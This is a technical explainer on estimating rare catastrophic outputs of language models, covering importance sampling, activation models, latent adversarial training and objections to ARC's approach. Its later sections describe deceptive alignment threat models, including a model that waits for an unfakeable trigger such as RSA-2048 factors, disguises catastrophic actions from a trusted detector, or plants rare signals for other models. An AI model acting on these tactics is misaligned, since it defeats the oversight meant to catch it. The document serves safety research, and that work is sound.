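The researchers also tested three models with about one billion parameters or fewer. They used an existing algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

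The activations that lead to a catastrophe usually fill a region, so a prompt whose activations fall anywhere in that region would cause the catastrophe, even if they don't exactly match the ones a search found. Mishra and colleagues' theorem covers only exact matches, and they leave approximate ones to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a failure found by searching activations could also occur with real text. To find out, developers would have to search for a prompt that reaches the region, but the method was meant to avoid searching for bad inputs.

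Impossible activations can also make the estimated rate badly wrong. Suppose a model stores the same number in two places and fails only if the two copies have different signs. This never happens on real text. But if approximation errors lower the correlation between the copies from 1 to 0.99 in a Gaussian centred on zero, their signs differ 4.5% of the time, and the search will wrongly report a serious risk.

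Allowing only activations that some input could produce creates a different problem. ARC imagines a function with N possible inputs that has a 50% chance of always returning 0 and a 50% chance of returning 1, a failure, on exactly one input. Telling the two cases apart is computationally infeasible, so a sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N). But a method restricted to possible activations gives the exact rate for some real input distribution, so it can return a positive number only if a failing input exists. Since it is infeasible to determine whether one does, the method generally has to return 0. ARC suggests tracking only summary properties such as means and covariances, even if no distribution has exactly those values.

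### Independent features

ARC's other method describes activations with features instead of a Gaussian. A feature is a direction in activation space that may correspond to a recognisable concept. To produce a sample, the method draws a strength a_j for each feature v_j, independently of the others, and adds up the results:

activation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

Because the features are independent, the estimated rate of a rare combination is again the product of the separate probabilities.

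Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. If the training data contains no catastrophes, the autoencoder may never learn the features that cause them. ARC's version starts from the features of one layer and computes a bound on how well a proposed set of features describes the next layer. Because it doesn't estimate this bound from samples, the bound can in principle reflect events that no sample contains.

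But the bound is still an average, so rare features have little effect on it, as with any surrogate fitted to minimise average error. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which could help predict catastrophes but be almost useless for describing typical inputs. ARC says finding a measure more sensitive to catastrophes is a major open question.

The method also needs an input distribution to start from. In the comments on the post, its author suggested training a sparse autoencoder on real inputs, or searching for the input distribution that maximises the estimated catastrophe rate, starting from the autoencoder's distribution or a random one. The author said this probably wouldn't work well in practice, but gave no reason. One likely problem is that the search would again favour the estimator's mistakes, including combinations of features that no text produces.

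### Four ways to estimate a rare output

Wu and Hilton tested estimates for language models on a much simpler problem. They chose a target token and estimated how often a model would rank it as the most likely next token, using this event in place of a catastrophe. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code.

The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight artificial distributions. Some distributions produced random English words, Spanish tokens, hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code. Another produced texts that began with "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by random capitals and punctuation. Apart from a few fixed tokens, the tokens in each input were independent of each other. For each distribution and model, the researchers selected up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and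 one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) optimises a table of token probabilities:

1. Start with the original token probabilities, P, and draw 256 inputs.
2. Use the model's gradient to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, the score the model gives to the target token. Average these estimates over the 256 inputs to get a score s for each token and position.
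3. Multiply each token's probability under P by exp(s/T), where T is a chosen constant, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
4. Draw new inputs from this distribution and repeat for 256 rounds, using a running average of the scores. Apply the usual importance weights to the successes and average the results.

Step 3 solves the same problem as the penalised search with a quadratic danger score, where T is the penalty per nat of divergence. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.1% and a score of 5, and all other tokens score 0, then T = 1 raises its probability to about 13%, at a divergence of 0.5 nats. T = 2 raises it to only 1.2%.

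ITGIS is close to a worst-case distribution search on text. It fits a linear surrogate to the target's logit, finds the surrogate's worst distribution, and refits the surrogate on that distribution. It differs mainly in maximising a logit instead of a failure rate, and in using the result only for estimation rather than for training.

A distribution that draws each token independently can't represent a failure that depends on a combination of tokens, just as a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance can't represent correlations between variables. Suppose a model fails when the last two tokens of its input are the same, and the original distribution draws each of them independently and uniformly from 1,000 tokens. A distribution that always repeats the token makes the model fail every time, at a divergence of 6.9 nats from the original, and still covers 1,000 different endings. If the tokens are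 independent, the model fails every time only if both positions are fixed to the same particular token, which doubles the divergence and leaves a single ending.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) allows such combinations. It multiplies the probability of each whole input by exp(target logit/T). The resulting values can't all be listed in a table, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to these new values. It discards the first third of the walk and weights the remaining successes as before.

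The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary activations. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works as follows:

1. Run about 65,000 inputs from P and record the model's final activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest activation vector that would make the model output the target token.
4. Split each recorded activation into its component along that vector and the remainder.
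5. Combine every component with every remainder, and compute the fraction of combinations that produce the target.

This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,000 real ones, and a shortcut counts the successes without checking each combination. The method helps most when both parts contribute equally to the target, in which case detecting a probability of one in a hundred million takes about 10,000 samples instead of a hundred million. If the component alone determines the output, the method has no advantage over sampling. Under a fitted Gaussian, the vector in step 3 is the most probable activation that gives the target, so it plays the same role as the dominating point in importance sampling.

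Gaussian logit difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, treats this gap as Gaussian, and estimates the probability that the gap is zero or less.

### Which estimates were best

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would get an infinite score, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions. A method that always guesses the best constant represents plain sampling.

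| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods, and all four beat plain sampling, though GLD only barely. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two. The researchers think this is because larger models are less linear and depend more on combinations of tokens. Results varied widely between distributions. With random Spanish tokens and the four-layer model, ITGIS scored 1.66 and MHIS 2.19, the reverse of their average order.

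QLD improved with more samples but plateaued while still worse than importance sampling. Its main weakness is therefore the assumption that the two parts are independent.

The fitted curve may have affected the ranking, and fitting it requires the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison without the curve, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so it returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

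The paper also introduced a method that searches among activations. It starts with a population drawn from a fitted distribution, keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, moves the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If it keeps half of them in each of 20 rounds, the estimated probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the three methods it was compared with on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily.

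The fitted distribution was a Student-t, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. In tuning tests, using a Gaussian instead gave a median loss about five times higher. This is direct evidence against using a Gaussian to describe a language model's activations when rare events matter, at least for small models.

### Lowering an estimate instead of fixing an input

Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower its estimated failure rate generalises adversarial training. An importance sampling estimate comes entirely from the failing inputs that the sampler found, so training can lower it only by stopping the model from failing on those inputs, which is essentially adversarial training.

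QLD can return a positive estimate without a single failing input, because it combines parts of different activations. Training could lower even that estimate if developers can differentiate it, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs a failing input. Minimising estimates therefore covers more cases, but this doesn't show that it works in them, and Wu and Hilton didn't train any model this way.

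The closest established technique is latent adversarial training, which finds small changes to a model's activations that cause bad outputs and trains the model to withstand them. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares latent adversarial training to sampling from a model of activations built by adding Gaussian noise to real ones.

Results from Mishra and colleagues suggest that training on activations can help with real text, even if no prompt produces those exact activations. They gave 572 harmful requests to a standard language model and to a version that had undergone latent adversarial training, forcing each reply to begin with "Here". The standard model complied with 93% of the requests and the trained version with none. But the trained version still complied with 91% when they steered its activations directly. The evidence comes from one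 pair of models, and the researchers judged compliance by matching phrases in the replies.

### From one token to a whole answer

Developers could block a single dangerous token, so the failures that matter involve longer outputs. Wu and Hilton note that a formal definition can still cover such failures. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 outputting "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs.

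Longer outputs make the calculation much harder. The model picks each token from its vocabulary and feeds it back in as input. A tiny change in the activations can change which token it picks, and everything after that may change too. In the discussion under ARC's post, a commenter doubted that estimates for a single pass through a network could extend to a long chain of such choices. The post's author expected this extension to be manageable, mainly because a single pass is already so hard to estimate that any method good enough for it would have to work with abstract concepts.

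Language models also often choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. The catastrophe rate is then an average over both prompts and replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed query, with about 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. For some queries, a harmful reply appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. A search that tried each prompt once would miss nearly all such failures.

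### Learning the input distribution from real data

All of Wu and Hilton's input distributions had known formulas, but the distribution of prompts people send to a chatbot doesn't. QLD and GLD need only samples of inputs, so developers could apply these methods unchanged to real prompts. Importance sampling and mechanistic estimates, however, need a description of the input distribution.

In 2026, ARC proposed learning that description from samples, while still analysing the model without them. The procedure has three steps:

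1. Assume a general form for the input distribution, with some unknown parameters. It could be a Gaussian with unknown mean, or the output of a generative model whose input is Gaussian noise.
2. Estimate the parameters from real inputs.
3. Compute the model's average output over the resulting distribution from its weights.

ARC treats the model and the world's data differently because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the data in that way. Samples are also the only way to learn some facts about inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework rather than advice about relationships.

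In ARC's simplest example, the input is a single Gaussian number with known variance and unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails when the input exceeds 5. From 10,000 inputs, developers can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, which gives the failure rate to within about 5%. Running the model on the same 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failures. Counting failures would take over a billion inputs to reach the same accuracy.

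The improvement depends on the assumed form being right. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a different source, with a mean of 5. Half of those inputs cause a failure, so the true rate is about 5 in 100,000, or about 175 times the estimate. This source hardly changes the estimated mean, and 10,000 samples would contain only about one input from it.

For text, the assumed form of the input distribution would probably be a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into prompts. A search could then adjust the mean and covariance of the noise, and every sample would still be text. If the generator is good, most samples would also be realistic. But the calculation would have to pass through the generator, which is also a large trained network, as well as the target model. ARC's reason for trusting data from the world doesn't automatically extend to a network trained to imitate that data.

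ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem, but it now sees a series of well-defined technical questions where it previously had no approach.

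## Which failures would the search miss?

Rarity alone doesn't hide a failure from the search. Suppose the input consists of 40 numbers and the model fails only when all 40 are positive. Under N(0, I), each number is positive half the time, independently of the others, so the catastrophe rate is

2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

Developers would have to draw about a trillion inputs to expect one failure. But if the search raises the mean of every number to m, the failure rate becomes Φ(m)⁴⁰, and the KL divergence from N(0, I) is 20m² nats. With m = 2, the divergence is 80 nats, and each number is positive 97.7% of the time, so all 40 are positive about 40% of the time.

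The search can find this shift if its surrogate represents the failure as 40 separate conditions. The logarithm of the predicted rate is then 40 ln Φ(m), with an initial slope of 0.80 for each mean. Raising every mean by 0.1 multiplies the rate by about 21 and adds only 0.2 nats of KL divergence. With 1,024 conditions, the initial slope for each mean is still 0.80, even though the rate on N(0, I) is below 10⁻³⁰⁸.

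Changing the covariance works even better in this example. If every mean stays at 0 and every variance at 1, but each pair of numbers has a correlation of 0.5, the numbers tend to rise and fall together, and all 40 are positive with probability 1/41, or 2.4%. The divergence is 12 nats. Shifting the means at the same divergence gives a probability of only 5 in 100,000.

A quadratic surrogate fitted to samples finds neither. A million inputs from N(0, I) will almost certainly contain no failures, so the best fit is zero everywhere and gives the search no slope to follow. The surrogate would need to detect a slope of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ per unit of each input, but predicting zero everywhere gives a root-mean-square error of just 10⁻⁶. Even the best quadratic, computed exactly from the formula instead of fitted to samples, would predict a failure rate of about 2 in a billion at m = 2, where the true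 rate is 40%.

The quadratic fails only because the detector outputs 0 or 1, so it treats 39 positive numbers the same as none. The quadratic would work with a danger score, such as a count of how many of the 40 numbers are positive, because a few thousand ordinary inputs are enough to show that each positive number raises the score.

Without such a score, the surrogate has to get the separate conditions from the structure of the model and the detector, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions. ARC has also worked on a problem, much closer to the 40-number example, in which an input must lie on the correct side of each of several randomly oriented planes. ARC's method starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one condition at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, whose average it can compute exactly.

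ARC judges this method by whether its squared error is smaller than sampling's, which is a weak standard for very rare events. In the 40-number example, a million samples give an expected squared error of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, but an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. A method can therefore beat sampling by this measure without providing any information to guide the search.

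### Separate regions and curved relations

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits badly when failures lie in separate regions. Suppose the model fails if either of its first two inputs exceeds 5. Shifting the first mean by 3 gives a catastrophe rate of 2.3% at 4.5 nats, but almost every failure is of the first kind. Shifting both means equally, for the same total distance, produces both kinds of failure, but the rate is only 0.4%.

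Developers could remove one kind of failure and then search again for the other. A mixture, in which each input is drawn from one of several Gaussians chosen at random, could find both in one round. If one Gaussian is shifted by 3 in the first direction and the other by 3 in the second, an equal mixture keeps the rate of 2.3% and produces both kinds of failure equally often. The mixture's predicted rate is the average of the rates for its Gaussians, so the same surrogate can compute it. The mixture's KL divergence has no simple formula, but it is at most the average for its Gaussians, here 4.5 nats.

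Each additional Gaussian over 784 inputs adds about 308,500 parameters. Several Gaussians may also settle on the same region, because separating them lowers the divergence only slightly, by at most ln K nats for K equally weighted Gaussians (0.69 nats for two). Developers might have to add an explicit reward for keeping them apart.

Failures that depend on an exact relation between inputs are harder to find. A Gaussian can represent a linear relation, such as two numbers being nearly equal, by becoming thin and tilted, but it can only fit a curved relation locally. For example, suppose the model fails when the third input equals the product of the first two, to within about 0.01. Near any one solution, this relation is almost flat, so a thin Gaussian can lie along it. If the first two inputs each vary by about 0.1, the Gaussian misses the correct product by about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it can't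 spread much wider than 0.1 in those inputs without often missing the failure.

Covering all the solutions in which the first two inputs lie between −2 and 2 would take about 400 Gaussians, each 0.2 wide in both directions. The number needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the relation. A generative model that turns Gaussian noise into inputs could follow the curve, but only if its developers built the relation into it or trained it on inputs that satisfy the relation.

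### Whether good estimates are possible

A former ARC researcher has raised four objections to low probability estimation, on which the search depends. The most serious, in the researcher's view, is that reliable estimates may be impossible for realistic models. Suppose someone sends a chatbot ten random words from a dictionary, and we want to estimate how often it will write at least 100 words and end with one particular death threat. A great many stories could lead to that ending, and nobody knows how to add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

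The evidence on this objection is mixed. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the methods inspired by ARC's approach did worse than importance sampling. Cumulant propagation has since beaten sampling on rare events, but only in small networks with random weights.

Accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even if the function is quick to compute. ARC accepts this but argues that the estimates only need to be accurate enough to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Its main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has harmful aims but behaves well while it thinks it is being trained or tested.

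Catastrophic actions are usually complicated, so a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident, but a deceptive model takes one deliberately whenever it mistakes a test for a real opportunity. If the harmless model's catastrophe rate is 10⁻³⁰ and the deceptive model's is 10⁻¹², estimates that are off by a factor of a million are still accurate enough to distinguish them.

ARC uses a logic puzzle to illustrate what a good enough estimate might look like. The model's input assigns true or false to each variable in a formula, and the model fails if the assignment satisfies every clause. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so for 200 clauses, assuming independence gives a failure rate of (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in a trillion. Finding out whether any input satisfies the whole formula may be infeasible, but for randomly chosen clauses, this estimate is correct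 on average.

The estimate could be far too low if training selected a formula with unusually many solutions. ARC hopes to correct the estimate using the same information that training used to select the formula. This would address the problem in principle, but ARC hasn't yet shown that it works for large trained networks.

*Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director, describes the research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director gives less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

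### Finding realistic inputs

Even a perfect estimator would miss failures caused by inputs outside the distribution it is given. The former researcher doubts that anyone can describe a complex distribution whose samples are all realistic and on which a model is unusually likely to misbehave.

ARC has some rough ideas for addressing this. Developers could add noise to the training inputs to widen the distribution. In the extreme case, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every catastrophic input, but most of its samples are nonsense. Developers could also start from the way a red team, a group that looks for failures, generates test inputs. For example, the team might have another AI system modify training inputs at random. This process defines a distribution, so developers could estimate how often it would find a failure, instead of running it and hoping to see one.

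These ideas are a partial reply because they require only some of the samples to be realistic. But failures on nonsense inputs could then dominate the estimate. Suppose one sample in a million is realistic, and the model fails on one in 100 realistic inputs and one in 10,000 nonsense inputs. Only about 0.01% of failures then occur on realistic inputs, so training could reduce the total failure rate by 99.9% without fixing any failures on realistic inputs. ARC acknowledges that failures on random inputs may be unrepresentative, but thinks reducing them might still make a model safer in practice.

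### Watching structure form during training

The researcher also warns that training against an estimate can exploit its errors, as in the moment propagation example, where the estimate fell but the failure rate didn't. ARC wants to prevent this by monitoring training and recording new structure as it appears in the weights. The estimator would receive this record as advice. If the model learned a scientific fact that people don't know and planned to use it to cause harm, the advice would contain that fact.

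ARC believes the finished weights may not be enough because of indistinguishability obfuscation, the cryptographic idea of rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. If a model's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing them would reveal no more than testing the model. Someone who had watched the structure form during training might still know what it was.

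The formal version of the plan is called "train and explain". ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes a comparable amount of time. The explanation should allow estimates at least as accurate as sampling, on average over the randomness in training. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

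This plan doesn't fully answer the objection. The conjecture starts with a training algorithm and then looks for a matching explaining algorithm. In the proposed method, training would depend on the estimates, so neither algorithm comes first. Developers would also need access to the training run, which they may not have if they started from someone else's model. In 2026, ARC wrote that it didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

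### Triggers that nobody can produce

A deceptive model could avoid mistaking tests for real opportunities by waiting for a signal that its developers can't fake. One such signal is the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has publicly identified these factors, and finding them is infeasible with current methods, but a proposed pair is easy to check. A model could behave well until someone factors the number and the factors appear in its input, then act catastrophically.

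A random string of 1,024 binary digits has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. This is roughly as rare as 1,024 numbers all being positive, but much harder for a search to find. In the positive-number example, the surrogate can represent each condition separately, and shifting any mean upwards increases the predicted rate. Here the model multiplies two numbers and checks the result. Its code doesn't show which digits the factors contain, so the search has no indication of which way to move.

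Training has the same difficulty. Even if the estimator correctly outputs a rate of 10⁻³⁰⁸, a much larger error elsewhere in the estimate will hide any change in that rate. The former researcher concludes that training would probably leave the model's plan intact.

ARC replies that the search should be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, developers could define a distribution in which every input contains the correct factors. They couldn't produce an input from it, but they could in principle reason about what the model would do on such inputs. Every input would, by definition, meet the condition that triggers the catastrophe, so the predicted rate of catastrophe could be high. However, ARC doesn't explain how to compute that rate or how a search would find this distribution. This reply also doesn't help the Gaussian version of the method, because anyone can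 sample from a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance.

A model might also choose a trigger based on its predictions about the future. ARC suggests that the estimator should represent the input distribution as well as the model does, so that it accounts for any dangerous input the model expects. This would require extracting what the model knows even if the model is trying to hide it. That is another unsolved problem, so the reply to the objection about hidden triggers is the least developed.

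### When the model fools the detector

Everything so far assumes that the catastrophe detector C is correct. In ARC's default design, a weaker but trusted AI system examines the target model's proposed action. It has more time than the target model, can question it about details and run experiments, and can reject anything it doesn't understand.

The estimate can be useful even if the detector misses some catastrophes. If a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one in a million inputs and the detector catches one in 1,000 of those actions, the measured rate is one in a billion, which can still be much higher than the rate for a harmless model. The method fails if the detector has no chance of catching certain catastrophic actions and the target model can identify which ones they are.

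Training can increase the number of failures the detector misses. Suppose a model acts catastrophically on 5% of inputs from D*, and the detector catches four fifths of these cases, for a measured rate of 4%. Training could reduce the measured rate to zero either by making the model safe on the inputs where the detector caught it, which lowers the true rate to 1%, or by teaching the model to disguise those actions, which leaves the true rate at 5%. Another search won't distinguish these outcomes, because it looks for inputs on which the same detector reports a catastrophe.

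A detector might also raise false alarms by judging some harmless actions catastrophic, much as image classifiers can badly misjudge slightly altered images. If harmless models trigger it once in a billion inputs, while a deceptive model makes a revealing mistake only once in a trillion, the measured rates won't distinguish them.

ARC's proposed remedy is the anomaly detector, which would flag outputs that pass C for an unusual reason. In 2026, ARC wrote that nobody had turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold. That year, a critic of ARC's plans pointed out that if a model behaves well throughout training because it is being deceptive, then deception is its usual reason for behaving well, so the detector would not flag it.

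### Inputs written by other models

ARC's reason for learning the input distribution from samples is that nothing has optimised the world's data to fool people, apart from possible data poisoning. The same critic argued that this is becoming less true as models write more of the data. People paste one chatbot's answers into another, search tools retrieve pages that models wrote, and AI agents receive messages from other agents.

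Sampling can measure how common different inputs are, even when models wrote them. But a model could deliberately send another model a signal that is extremely rare in the data and makes that model fail. If one message in a billion contains such a signal, a sample of 10,000 messages will almost certainly miss it. Nothing in that sample would lead a fitted Gaussian to give the signal more than a negligible probability, even if the sending model could produce it at any time.
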